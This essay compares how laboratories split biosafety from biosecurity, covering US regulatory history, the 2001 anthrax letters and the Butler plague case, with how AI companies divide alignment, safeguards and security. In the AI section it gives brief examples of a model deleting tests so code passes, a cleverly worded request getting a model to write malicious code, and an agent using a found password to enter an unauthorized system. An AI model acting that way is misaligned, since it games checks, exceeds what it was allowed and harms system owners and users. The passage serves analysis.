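# What the separation of biosafety and biosecurity teaches about organizing AI labs

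## What biosafety, biosecurity and AI teams are meant to prevent

Laboratories that study dangerous microbes have two protective jobs. Biosafety means preventing the accidental release of biological agents, such as bacteria and viruses, and accidental exposure to them. Biosecurity means preventing the loss, theft, deliberate release or misuse of those agents and of knowledge about them. Life-science institutions have often given the two jobs to different regulators and committees under different rules, and some have since tried to reunite them.

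Companies that build advanced AI models have a similar problem. A model can do damage because it behaves in ways its developers never intended, or because somebody uses or steals it for a harmful purpose. The experience of biological laboratories is therefore useful evidence on whether an institution that can cause harm both by accident and by enabling misuse should have the same people guard against both.

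### Accidents and misuse in the laboratory

Official definitions mostly separate biosafety from biosecurity by intent. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a comparison of national rules by the US Congress's audit office, puts accidental exposure and release under biosafety, and loss, theft, deliberate release and misuse under biosecurity. A participant at a 2003 meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that bans germ weapons, said more briefly that biosafety protects people from microbes and biosecurity protects microbes from people. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Sécurité et sûreté biologiques* (2008), a background paper for a later treaty meeting, repeats that formula and adds that the methods for the two are often similar but sometimes conflict.

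In 2003 and 2004, people caught the virus that causes SARS, a severe respiratory disease, in laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing. These infections were biosafety failures. The World Health Organization's *Biorisk management* (2006), its first guidance devoted to laboratory biosecurity, says those accidents prompted better national biosafety policies.

The best-known biosecurity failure is the anthrax mailings of 2001, which killed five people in the United States. According to *Biosecurity History* by ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, investigators traced the spores to a batch that had been sent to several research laboratories. They concluded that an employee of one of those laboratories, an Army institute, had carried out the attack alone. If so, he was an insider, someone who misuses authorized access. Better masks and ventilation would not have stopped him,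 and background checks do not protect a careful, honest researcher whose glove tears.

Some controls serve both biosafety and biosecurity, and restricted access is the clearest example. ASPR quotes the fifth edition of the main US laboratory manual, which lists access restrictions among the means of biosafety and describes limiting access as the way to achieve biosecurity. WHO's 2006 guidance adds self-closing doors, break-resistant windows and emergency plans as shared controls. It also notes that an ordinary biosafety assessment already records which organisms a laboratory holds, where they are and who needs access to them. A security assessment can start from the same facts.

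A locked door serves biosafety by keeping out people who don't know the procedures, and biosecurity by keeping out people who might steal something. A skilled microbiologist with bad intentions would know the procedures, so some laboratories also assess what ASPR calls personnel suitability, which covers whether staff are honest, have sound judgment, and are vulnerable to coercion.

### The four biosafety levels

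Laboratories match their precautions to the agent and the work, using four biosafety levels. In the United States these levels come from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health publish together. As GAO summarizes them, level 1 is for well-understood agents that don't consistently make healthy adults ill, and staff work at an open bench in coats and gloves. Level 2 is for moderate-risk agents that may cause disease if someone accidentally inhales them, swallows them or gets them on the skin. Staff do any step that could splash or create a fine spray inside a safety cabinet, which is a ventilated enclosure. Level 3 is for agents that may travel through the air and kill, so staff do all work in the cabinet and may need respirators. Level 4 is for agents that pose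 a high risk of airborne spread and may cause life-threatening disease with no vaccine or treatment. These laboratories are airtight and filter their exhaust air, and staff may have to wear full-body suits. Laboratories at levels 3 and 4 are called high-containment laboratories.

The manual is advisory. Binding US rules for select agents, the listed pathogens and toxins that need special control, come from separate statutes. Higher biosafety levels bring stricter security as well as stricter containment, but the scale mainly measures the harm an accident could do and is a poor guide to what a thief might want. Under WHO's 2006 guidance, laboratories should protect all "valuable biological materials", including vaccine strains and harmless organisms of scientific or commercial value, so even a level 1 organism may need guarding.

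### A word with several meanings

"Biosafety" has had a fairly stable meaning, but the meaning of "biosecurity" has changed. US health officials told GAO that the word first appeared in the 1970s, in connection with food, agriculture and environmental health. In the late 1990s, people began using it more consistently to mean protecting biological materials from theft, loss or intentional release. *What is Biosecurity*, from the US nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), also puts the agricultural meaning first, but dates one of the first agricultural definitions to the 1980s.

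On farms and at national borders, biosecurity still means keeping pests and diseases out. In a laboratory it means nearly the opposite, keeping dangerous material inside and accessible only to authorized people. WHO adopted the phrase "laboratory biosecurity" in 2006 to distinguish this narrower sense.

Translation adds to the confusion. In 2008, BWPP, a civil-society project that reported on the weapons treaty's meetings, noted that a number of languages have a single term for both biosafety and biosecurity. For example, the *Biosafety* entry in the thesaurus of EU-OSHA, the European workplace-safety agency, gives *biosécurité* as the French for biosafety. The French version of the 2008 treaty paper uses the same word for biosecurity when it quotes guidelines on securing collections of microbes.

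*Competing Responsibilities* (2010), the report of a meeting that the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) held with two university associations, observes that Americans often describe biosafety and biosecurity as separate concepts with separate activities, while many countries describe a single concept. WHO has moved toward the single-concept view. Its *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) calls the two inseparable and places them on one continuum, with protective equipment toward the biosafety end, information security toward the biosecurity end, and access restriction, inventories and training in the overlap. Biorisk management is the usual name for managing this whole range in a laboratory as one system.

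### Alignment, safeguards and security

People who work on AI also have trouble distinguishing "safety" from "security". In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) propose separating them by intent, much as the laboratory definitions do. In their account, AI safety is about avoiding unintended harm and AI security is about withstanding deliberate attack.

The paper's main example, from computer networks, shows why the right way to detect a changed message depends so much on whether someone changed it on purpose. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and Bob recomputes it and compares. If noise has changed the message, the two numbers will almost always differ. But if Eve alters the message deliberately, she can compute a new checksum to match, and Bob will notice nothing. To detect deliberate changes,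 Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob.

Inside an AI company it helps to distinguish three kinds of work, though each company draws its own lines between them.

Alignment is the work of making an AI model pursue the aims its developers intend. Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix a program so that it passes its tests, and the model deletes the tests. The model pursued the wrong aim, even though the user was honest and there was no attacker.

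Safeguards are measures meant to stop users from getting harmful help from a model. They include training the model to refuse certain requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. A safeguard fails when, for example, a cleverly worded request gets the model to write malicious code.

Security means protecting model weights, systems and data from theft, tampering and unauthorized access. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. An intruder or employee who steals a copy can run the model without the company's filters and try to train away its refusals.

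Safeguards are the hardest of the three to classify as either safety or security. Lin and colleagues count a deliberate attempt to get past a model's filters as a security matter, but note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 puts malicious use under safety. Both choices are defensible, because the user in the example means harm, which suggests security, but may well be a paying customer who hasn't broken into any system.

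These teams correspond only roughly to their laboratory counterparts. Alignment resembles biosafety because both deal with harm that nobody intended. Security resembles the part of biosecurity that protects freezers and records. Safeguards most resemble the part that deals with misuse of knowledge, including the results of dual-use research of concern, which is legitimate research that somebody could directly misapply to cause serious harm.

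The analogy to biology is weakest for alignment, because an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) takes actions of its own, unlike a virus in a freezer. Some of an agent's mistakes could look exactly like attacks. For example, an agent might come across a password while working for an honest user and log in to a system that nobody authorized it to enter. This would be an alignment failure, because no person intended harm, but to the system's owner it would still be a break-in.

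### Four kinds of separation

Arguments about whether to "separate" safety from security often run together four different things.

- Separate concepts: people have two ideas, and usually two words, for preventing accidents and preventing misuse.
- Separate rules: different laws, standards or company policies govern each job.
- Separate teams: different people do the work, with their own training and budgets.
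- Separate reporting lines: the teams answer to different superiors, so that nobody below the top of the organization can settle a dispute between them.

An institution can have some of these without the others. WHO treats biosafety and biosecurity as two concepts and publishes a separate manual for each. Yet under its 2024 guidance, a single institutional committee reviews both kinds of issue, and one person may serve as both biosafety and biosecurity officer. Conversely, a country with one word for both ideas could still have health inspectors check a lab's ventilation and police check its locks.

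Similarly, an AI company's alignment and security teams could work separately day to day and still report to one executive, or a single written policy could bind several teams that rarely speak to each other. So a company can't decide how many teams to have just from evidence that two concepts overlap, or who the teams should report to just from evidence that there should be two.

### Gaps, duplication and conflict

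Dividing the work can go wrong in three ways, and joining it up can fail to cure any of them.

An organization can leave a gap, a hazard that nobody has the job of preventing, when it adds a new concern to rules it wrote for an older one. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, explains in a handbook for laboratory workers that regulations on infectious agents deal mainly with staff safety and are often part of general workplace law. Security has often received attention only where it overlapped with biosafety.

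Definitions can also leave gaps. A vial might go missing because somebody miscounted or threw it away by mistake. As far as anybody knows, no one has fallen ill and nothing has escaped, so the loss doesn't clearly meet the usual definition of a biosafety failure. WHO's 2024 definition of biosecurity covers accidental loss, but NTI's covers only deliberate misuse. If the biosafety office handles only exposure and release, and the biosecurity office uses NTI's definition, neither may be responsible for the missing vial.

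Duplication is doing the same work twice for the same purpose. GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication*, a guide for people who evaluate government programs, distinguishes it from two looser conditions. Fragmentation means that more than one agency works in the same broad area, and overlap means that agencies or programs have similar goals, activities or beneficiaries. Duplication means that two or more of them provide the same services to the same beneficiaries. Two inspectors visiting one laboratory is an example of fragmentation, which becomes duplication if both count the vials in the same freezer and ask for the same form.

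Here too, the wording of definitions can cause the trouble. ASPR puts the prevention of unintentional release under biosafety but also includes accidental release in its definition of laboratory biosecurity, so two offices following its text closely would both claim the same spill. This overlap can be useful because a second check sometimes catches what the first one missed, but it takes staff time, and each office may rely on the other.

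Biosafety and biosecurity conflict when a measure that reduces one risk increases the other. WHO's 2006 guidance gives several examples. Locks that keep intruders out can also slow a fire crew, and staff must be able to leave quickly in an emergency without leaving the pathogens unsecured. Warning signs on laboratory doors used to name the agents inside, which helps rescuers but also thieves. WHO's biosafety manual now recommends a sign that shows only the biosafety level, the responsible investigator's name and telephone number, and emergency contacts. The 2008 treaty paper describes the same problem in transport, where a clear label on a package protects the people who handle it but also helps a thief identify it.

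AI developers face a similar problem. Lin and colleagues point out that openness about how a model works helps people find its faults but may also show attackers its weaknesses. A single manager responsible for both risks would still have to decide how much to disclose, while two managers would have to agree or take the dispute to someone above them.

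## How the United States came to have two sets of laboratory rules

American laboratories got most of their biosafety rules from scientists and research funders in the 1970s and 1980s, and most of their biosecurity rules from antiterrorism laws that Congress passed between 1996 and 2002. Nobody designed the two sets to fit together. *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (2009), a Congressional Research Service report, called biosafety and biosecurity closely related but found that their practices and oversight had "mainly developed independently".

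### Safety rules tied to funding

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from, say, a tumor virus might escape and infect people. In 1974 a group of leading researchers asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide how to resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. The meeting did more than any other to shape American biosafety, but it dealt only with accidents because the organizers left biological weapons off the agenda.

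The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, issued Guidelines based on the Asilomar recommendations in 1976. NIH had no general power to regulate laboratories, so it made compliance a condition of its grants. As GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) explains, the Guidelines cover all recombinant DNA research at any institution that receives NIH money for such research. A university with a single grant of this kind must therefore follow them even in projects that a company pays for. An institution with no such grant can ignore them, though many companies follow them voluntarily. (The government moved to replace the Guidelines in 2026.)

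Most review happens locally. Each institution under the Guidelines must have an Institutional Biosafety Committee, which can demand stricter precautions for a recombinant DNA experiment or forbid it. In 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service, that authority covered only recombinant DNA. A researcher who grew an unmodified virus from a patient's blood might never have to submit the work to the committee, even if the virus was more dangerous than anything the committee reviewed.

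The biosafety manual that CDC and NIH first published in 1984 also covers natural organisms. It is advisory, but federal grants and contracts generally require laboratories to follow it, and some agencies impose it on their own laboratories.

### Security rules tied to a list

The security rules began with the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, which Congress passed after the Oklahoma City bombing. The act directed the health secretary to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer between laboratories. The resulting rules took effect in April 1997 and did not cover possession, so a laboratory that already had anthrax bacteria and never sent or received any did not have to register.

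Congress went much further after the anthrax letters of 2001. The USA PATRIOT Act of that year made it a crime for certain people, including some foreigners and people with criminal records, to transport or receive select agents. It also made it a crime for anyone to knowingly possess any biological agent, whether or not it is a select agent, of a type or in a quantity that a peaceful purpose doesn't justify.

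The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 extended the select agent rules from transfer to possession and use. Laboratories now had to register, and the FBI had to check everyone who wanted access against criminal, immigration and national security databases. An institution that broke the rules could be fined up to $500,000 per violation. The Act also gave the Agriculture Department matching powers over agents that threaten animals and plants, and the department and CDC run the Select Agent Program together. The Congressional Research Service counted about 200 institutions that gave away or destroyed their select agents instead of registering.

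These security laws also impose biosafety duties. A registered laboratory must have written biosafety and security plans, and inspectors check both using checklists based partly on the CDC/NIH manual. The manual's advice therefore comes closest to being law for pathogens that the government listed largely because terrorists might use them.

That is a poor way to choose which laboratories need binding safety rules. Despite the laboratory infections of 2003 and 2004, the government did not make the SARS virus a select agent until 2012. Conversely, according to the Congressional Research Service, laboratories could handle 30 of the 73 human and animal select agents and toxins on the 2009 list at biosafety level 2 for some procedures.

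### One laboratory under both sets of rules

Suppose that in 2009 a company funded only by private investors is developing a treatment for hantavirus, which people catch from rodents and can die from. Its scientists grow the virus and modify its genes. The manual recommended level 3 precautions for hantavirus, but that year GAO cited the virus as an example of a dangerous pathogen that the Select Agent Program did not cover.

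| Rules | What brings a laboratory under them | This company |
|---|---|---|
| NIH Guidelines | NIH money for recombinant DNA research | Exempt, because it takes no NIH money |
| CDC/NIH biosafety manual | Federal grants and contracts, or select agent registration | Can treat it as advice |
| Select agent rules | Possession, use or transfer of a listed agent | Exempt, because hantavirus is not on the list |
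| Workplace safety law | Employing people | Covered |
| Biological weapons law | Possession of any agent without a peaceful purpose | Covered, but medical research is a lawful purpose |

Under these rules, no federal agency had to inspect the company's containment before work began, run background checks on its staff or look at its inventory. The select agent rules did not require the company to report a missing vial. Federal workplace inspectors could visit, but their job was to protect the employees. The neighbors had to rely on state or local rules and on the company's own care.

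If the company had received even one NIH grant for recombinant DNA work, it would have needed a biosafety committee, but still no background checks. Work on Ebola virus would have required it to register, undergo FBI background checks, and have its safety and security inspected, even without public funding.

Private laboratories of this kind can also go unnoticed. Officials discovered by luck that an illegal biotech business in Reedley, California, was storing human pathogens without proper biosafety. *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States* (Gillum, Moritz and Koblentz, 2024) calls the case a cautionary tale. Unregistered laboratories are a security problem too. Intelligence officials told GAO that a determined scientist could easily take a small amount of a select agent from a registered laboratory and grow more of it in an unregistered one.

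### Uncounted laboratories and repeated inspections

Federal biodefense money set off a boom in laboratory construction after 2001, and Congress asked GAO who was keeping track of the laboratories. GAO surveyed 12 federal agencies for *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007). None was responsible for tracking all the country's biosafety level 3 and level 4 laboratories, and none knew how many there were. Several said they needed to know, including the FBI, which wanted the information for forensic investigations.

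Other attempts to count these laboratories had been incomplete. One NIH institute identified 277 level 3 laboratories, but few of those it surveyed replied. The health and homeland security departments estimated that there were 630 laboratories at levels 3 and 4, but they relied heavily on select agent registrations, which omit laboratories that work only with unlisted pathogens. CDC could count the laboratories registered with it. It had 415 at level 3 in 2004 and 1,362 in 2008, while the number of its inspectors rose only from 25 to 28.

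In 2009 GAO recommended that the National Security Advisor name a single body to assess how many high-containment laboratories the country needed and how much risk they posed together. The White House refused. According to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013), the National Security Staff replied, without further explanation, that spending resources that way was not in the interests of national security. The White House science office considered such an assessment "unnecessarily broad and cumbersome". It also denied that the number of laboratories or the overall risk had increased.

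GAO answered the point about risk with probability theory. If each laboratory independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident each year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one such accident in a year among *n* laboratories would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 34% for 415 laboratories and 74% for 1,362. The risk at each laboratory is the same in both cases, so somebody has to look at all of them together to notice the increase. The argument assumes that the new laboratories add to the old ones. If they replaced older and more dangerous ones, the total risk could fall.

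Little had changed by 2014, when CDC staff in Atlanta may have been exposed to live anthrax. That July, GAO testified in *High-Containment Laboratories* (2014) that no federal body was responsible for strategic planning and that experts and officials considered oversight fragmented and largely self-policing.

Some registered laboratories, meanwhile, had more inspections than they needed. GAO's *Overlap and Duplication* (2013) found that, of the 374 institutions registered for select agents between fiscal years 2009 and 2011, 55 (15%) had separate inspections from more than one federal agency within two years. These tended to be large institutions, and they held a third of all the registered laboratories. An average inspection cost the institution nearly $15,000 and took 380 hours of staff time. One Army laboratory went through eight inspections and reviews in just over two years.

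Overlapping inspections did not always duplicate each other. GAO asked the 55 institutions which of nine on-site activities, such as staff interviews and inventory checks, both sets of inspectors had carried out. The average was three when the second agency was the Transportation Department, because its inspectors mostly looked at packaging and shipping. It was five for the Department of Homeland Security and seven for the Army's inspector general.

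### Which faults came from separating safety and security?

Laboratories were inspected repeatedly because each department that regulated, owned or funded them carried out the same inspection. Inspectors from CDC and from the agriculture, homeland security and defense departments all examined both biosafety and biosecurity, so merging the two could not have reduced the repetition.

Coordination between departments seemed to help. CDC and the Agriculture Department gave the Transportation Department a yearly list of laboratories that had shipped select agents. The Transportation Department gave both agencies 30 days' notice of its laboratory visits and sent them the results. GAO thought this arrangement was working. It was less confident about joint inspections, which save little if each agency still applies its own standards and writes its own report.

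The lack of a total count of laboratories was also mainly a failure of coordination between departments. Each department built the laboratories it needed for its own mission, and none was responsible for counting them all. CDC was responsible for both safety and security at the laboratories it registered, but it had no information about the others.

Even a single agency can divide its work badly. When the Agriculture Department began regulating select agents, it split the work between its plant service and its veterinary service. USDA OIG, the department's internal auditor, found that no official was coordinating the two, partly because managers did not believe anyone knew enough about both plant and animal pathogens.

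The gap in the hantavirus example is different, because the separation of safety from security is partly to blame for it. Congress wrote binding laws against theft and terrorism but left accidents largely to grant conditions and advice. As a result, a private laboratory came under detailed federal biosafety rules only if its pathogen was on the security list. Still, a single law covering both risks would have missed the same company if it had used the same list. A law covering every high-containment laboratory would close the gap, and Congress could assign either one agency or two to administer it.

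An accident at Texas A&M University also suggests that joint oversight has limits. In February 2006 a worker there helped with an experiment on *Brucella*, a select agent that causes a long, feverish illness. She wore loose-fitting glasses, which were adequate for her usual work with tuberculosis because people usually catch it by breathing it in. *Brucella* can also enter through the eyes, and investigators concluded that this was how she was infected. She had no training in *Brucella*, which was a safety failure, and no authorization to work with it, which was a security violation.

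One program was responsible for both safety and security, and its inspectors visited the university 13 days after a worker was exposed. According to GAO, they could not have known about the exposure because the worker herself did not yet know. Doctors confirmed the infection in April, but the university did not report it to CDC, which suspended its select agent work in 2007. Having one regulator for safety and security had not given the university any more reason to report its mistakes.

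### The proposal for a single agency

Gillum, Moritz and Koblentz want to replace much of this system with a National Biosafety and Biosecurity Agency. It would run the Select Agent Program, issue import permits for pathogens, and oversee dual-use research, shipping and laboratory animals. It would also turn the advice in the biosafety manual into enforceable standards for high-containment laboratories, keep a register of all such laboratories, and investigate accidents. Its authority would include research without public funding.

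The best argument for a new agency is that the existing ones have other priorities. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up, reports in *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology* (2025) that many agencies see their biosafety and biosecurity duties as peripheral and have little incentive to take them on. NIH, for instance, exists to fund research, and strict enforcement may delay that research. Gillum and colleagues would therefore keep the new agency separate from any body that funds life science, and would not let it fund or conduct high-risk biological research.

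A related argument is that the White House has nobody to turn to when a new danger appears. *Transforming American Biosecurity*, a 2026 briefing paper from the Federation of American Scientists, gives the example that the government took 13 years to update its guidance on how companies that make DNA to order should screen orders for dangerous sequences. The paper predicts that a dedicated agency could have introduced screening in 18 months, but that figure is a guess, because no such agency has ever existed.

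Supporters also argue that a single agency would close the gap for private research, but this is a weaker reason to create one because the gap comes from the law. Gillum and colleagues accept that the agency they propose would need new powers from Congress to regulate the private sector, and Congress could give the same powers to CDC.

The proposal has respectable backing. The commission, whose eleven members included four sitting members of Congress, unanimously recommended a consolidated body, and NTI (2025) also called on Congress to create an agency. But not all of these endorsements are independent, because Sam Weiss Evans, who led the commission's biosecurity work, is now at the Federation of American Scientists and is the named contact for its briefing paper.

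The proposal itself raises some of the objections. It predicts legal and bureaucratic trouble in moving programs out of their present departments, and political resistance to any new agency. It also says the agency would need new money, since much of its work is not currently any agency's job. Responsibility would still be divided, because the Environmental Protection Agency would keep its authority over modified microbes released outdoors and the new agency would have to coordinate with workplace safety regulators.

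Other objections appear in *Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), a set of mostly sympathetic replies to a later article by Gillum. A former FBI agent wrote that in his experience the earliest warnings came from people, such as a graduate student who noticed something odd or a facility manager who saw work that didn't match its stated purpose, and never from select agent lists or fixed rules. He would put more effort into educating scientists. This is one man's experience, but it fits the Texas A&M case, in which inspectors could not detect problems that nobody had reported to them.

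Franz (2026), in the same collection, fears that the rules will change with each administration. Biosecurity once had broad support from both parties, but it has become a partisan issue since the COVID-19 pandemic. A single agency might make this worse, because a president who wanted to change direction would need to take control of only one institution. But the present system has not prevented abrupt changes either. In May 2025, a year after the Biden administration published its policy on dual-use research, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it.

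The agency was still only a proposal in the fall of 2026. The nearest thing to progress was a bipartisan bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* (2026) describes it mainly as a plan for screening DNA orders. According to the Federation of American Scientists, section 6 would require the White House to look for gaps in biosafety and biosecurity oversight and plan how to consolidate it, which might or might not lead to a new agency. *Sam Weiss Evans on Transforming American Biosecurity*, NC State's announcement of a fall talk, describes the agency itself as the subject of draft legislation in Congress.

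## The anthrax letters and the Butler prosecution

Two criminal cases suggest opposite lessons about how much safety and security staff should tell each other. In 2002, a safety inquiry at an Army laboratory recorded odd behavior by Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher whom the FBI named years later as the sender of the anthrax letters. In 2003, Thomas Butler, a plague researcher in Texas, reported that vials were missing, and the FBI was questioning him within hours. He eventually went to prison, mostly for offenses unrelated to the missing vials.

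### The case against Bruce Ivins

In September and October 2001 somebody mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two senators and to media organizations in New York and Florida. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), at least 22 people caught anthrax, half of them by inhaling spores and half through the skin. Five of those who inhaled spores died. Another 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and one contaminated mail center in New Jersey stayed closed for more than three years.

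The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID), at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had kept since the early 1980s. The FBI had no complete list of the other laboratories that held the strain, because the rules then covered only transfers, not possession. Subpoenas eventually showed that only about 15 laboratories had it, though several experts had assumed it was widespread.

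In 2007, after years of genetic work, the FBI concluded that the spores came from a single flask, which Ivins had created and maintained at USAMRIID. Investigators then examined everyone with access to it and ruled out all but Ivins. Their case rested on his skill with spores, his late hours in the laboratory before each mailing, his mental health, and what they took to be attempts to mislead them. Prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment when he took an overdose. He died on July 29, 2008, so no jury heard the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

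The scientific evidence in that case is weaker than the FBI suggested. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, examined it in *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case* (2011) quotes the committee's vice chair saying that the science alone could not settle where the spores came from. The committee also disputed the FBI's claim that only Ivins had the expertise to prepare them, but it took no position on his guilt. GAO later found that the genetic testing had at times lacked precision, consistency and adequate standards, according to PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation* (2014).

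Prosecutors had also argued that Ivins gave the FBI a false sample from his flask to hide his involvement. ProPublica's *Did Ivins Give the FBI a Fake Sample of His Own Anthrax* reports that he made four sets of samples available and that three of them tested positive for the genetic variants the FBI was looking for, which is odd if he was trying to conceal a match.

None of this clears Ivins, but investigators had already spent years pursuing the wrong man. Steven Hatfill, another former USAMRIID scientist, turned out never to have had access to the rooms that held the flask. *Leaks, Focus on Single Suspect Undercut Anthrax Probe* (Willman, 2008) reported that the government agreed to pay him $5.82 million to settle a lawsuit.

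### What the Army's safety inquiry knew

In December 2001, while USAMRIID was analyzing the letters for the FBI, Ivins secretly tested his own office for anthrax. He swabbed about 20 places, including a junior technician's desk, computer and telephone, and about half the samples seemed to contain the bacteria. He cleaned the contaminated spots and told only his senior technician, not the junior one whose desk was contaminated.

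The following April, two researchers had a small spill inside the containment laboratory. Ivins's supervisor tested the area, found light contamination, cleaned it, and told him not to take samples without permission. A week after the spill he took some anyway. He found anthrax bacteria outside containment in a changing room, in his office, and on a hatch for passing material out of the laboratory, and this time he reported it.

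The Army then surveyed the whole building, taking 1,074 samples. Laboratory tests confirmed only two as virulent anthrax, one from the changing room and one from a bookcase in Ivins's office. Tests confirmed 27 of Ivins's own samples as anthrax bacteria, though not all were the Ames strain.

An Army colonel, David Hoover, investigated and finished his report in May 2002. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthrax Leaks Blamed on Lax Safety Habits* describes his findings that staff did not routinely check or decontaminate the laboratories where they handled anthrax, and that some safety supervisors had inadequate training. Hoover could not determine where the escaped spores had come from, but thought some might have come in with containers of evidence from the mailings. The institute tightened its monitoring, training, record-keeping and access controls, but disciplined nobody for safety violations.

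In a sworn statement to Hoover, Ivins said that he had kept no records in December because somebody might obtain them under the Freedom of Information Act, and that he had been afraid of alarming a very busy institute. A safety investigator would see a scientist who had ignored procedure but found a real problem, while a detective would also see a man with access to the strain used in the letters who had secretly cleaned up anthrax during a murder investigation and deliberately kept no record of it.

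So the safety inquiry did contain a lead that criminal investigators needed, though not proof. The Department of Justice later argued that Ivins knew where to swab because he knew where he had spread the spores. Ivins said he had swabbed harder than the Army's surveyors, over larger areas, and had picked dusty corners. His explanation isn't absurd, given how poor safety habits in the building were.

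It is less clear who failed to pass the lead on. Soon after Ivins's death, Warrick, Goldstein and Hernandez wrote in *Anthrax scientist's disquieting descent* that the Army inquiry had described his behavior in detail, yet he had not emerged as a suspect. Scientific American's *A steady stream of clues pointed to Ivins during FBI anthrax investigation*, which summarizes New York Times reporting, lists the secret swabbing among the clues the FBI ignored. The Justice Department's account of the swabbing does not give the date the FBI learned of it.

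Secrecy cannot explain the whole delay. CIDRAP News' *Anthrax escapes lab room at USAMRIID; one worker exposed* (2002) shows that the Army told reporters about the escaped spores within days. The Washington Times (2006) described Ivins's unauthorized tests at least eight months before the FBI traced the spores to his flask. More likely, nobody looking for a suspect read the safety file. The FBI was also relying on USAMRIID, and on Ivins himself, for technical help. Ivins kept his access to the laboratories that handled the Ames strain until November 1, 2007, the day agents searched his house, according to CBS News.

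Better sharing of the safety file might have shortened the investigation, but it would not have prevented the deaths, because Ivins did the swabbing after the attacks. If Ivins was guilty, the information that might have prevented the attacks was in his medical records. In 2009 a federal judge authorized a panel of mostly psychiatrists to study them. Good Morning America's *Report 2001 Anthrax Attacks Preventable* quotes the panel's finding that evidence of "disqualifying behaviors was readily available in the medical record" if anyone had looked.

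The panel had the benefit of hindsight, and it was not entirely independent. CBS News reported that the Justice Department had asked for the review and that the panel's chairman had consulted with the FBI on the anthrax investigation.

### Thomas Butler's missing vials

Butler was chief of infectious diseases at Texas Tech University's medical campus in Lubbock. In April 2002 he collected samples of plague bacteria from patients in Tanzania and brought them back for study. On January 13, 2003, he reported that 30 vials were missing from his laboratory. According to the Fifth Circuit's ruling in *United States v. Butler* (2005), FBI agents reached Lubbock within hours. Butler eventually told them he had destroyed the vials by accident.

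Between 1998 and 2001, two drug companies paid Butler for clinical studies under what the court called "shadow" contracts. The university received half of the money for each patient and Butler received the other half, apparently without the university's knowledge. The university began looking into the payments in July 2002. On January 9, 2003, four days before Butler reported the missing vials, it wrote to him that it would investigate further.

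In April 2003 a grand jury indicted Butler on 15 counts, 14 concerning the plague bacteria and one concerning his taxes. In August it added 54 counts about his contracts with drug companies and with the Food and Drug Administration, which had paid for some of his plague research. A trial jury reached its verdicts that December.

| Charges | Counts | Guilty | Not guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transporting, exporting or mislabeling plague bacteria | 12 | 3 | 9 |
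| Lying to the FBI about plague bacteria | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Tax | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Theft, fraud and embezzlement over contracts | 54 | 44 | 10 |
| Total | 69 | 47 | 22 |

Butler's three plague-related convictions all concerned one FedEx parcel he sent to Tanzania in September 2002. The jury found that he had exported the bacteria without a license, broken the rules on shipping hazardous material, and falsely described the contents as "laboratory materials". Butler said he was returning samples that belonged to the Tanzanian government. Prosecutors showed that he had shipped dangerous goods correctly more than 30 times before.

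In March 2004 the judge sentenced Butler to 24 months in prison on each count, to run at the same time, and three years of supervised release. He also ordered him to pay a $15,000 fine, $38,675 in restitution to the university, and a $4,700 court assessment. The range under the federal sentencing guidelines was 78 to 97 months.

The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Excerpt from Sentencing Hearing* (2004) records the judge's reasons for the reduction. The sentencing guidelines assign each type of offense a number, and the unlicensed export started at 26. The judge took off 12 because Butler had done it only once, the amount was tiny, the parcel arrived safely, and an official had testified that Butler would probably have received a license if he had asked. The judge then added two for obstruction of justice, which left the export at 16 and the financial crimes at 18.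 He made a further reduction for Butler's medical work, which he credited with saving millions of lives. The appeals court upheld the convictions and the sentence in October 2005.

The jury acquitted Butler of lying to the FBI about the missing vials, and most of the convictions that sent him to prison had nothing to do with microbes. But his report of the missing vials brought in the FBI, and it's hard to see how prosecutors would otherwise have come across a parcel that had arrived safely four months earlier. He asked the court to try the plague charges separately from the financial ones, and it refused. Other scientists could reasonably conclude that if they reported a loss, the government might investigate everything else they had done.

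Many of Butler's colleagues were angry about his prosecution. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) keeps an archive on the case that includes an open letter of protest from his colleagues and supporters. Miller reported in *Thomas Butler loses appeal* that a National Academy of Sciences committee had met to discuss how to help Butler find work after prison.

### Did security rules stop people reporting?

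The best figures on reporting come from the select agent rules, which require laboratories to report any theft, loss or release. *Pathogen security* (2015), a CDC review, cites a count of 727 such reports between 2004 and 2010, of which 639 were for releases, 88 for losses and none for thefts. Investigators confirmed only one of the losses, a fungus that the FBI concluded had been destroyed at a commercial shipping facility. Laboratories made 3,412 transfers of select agents in the same period.

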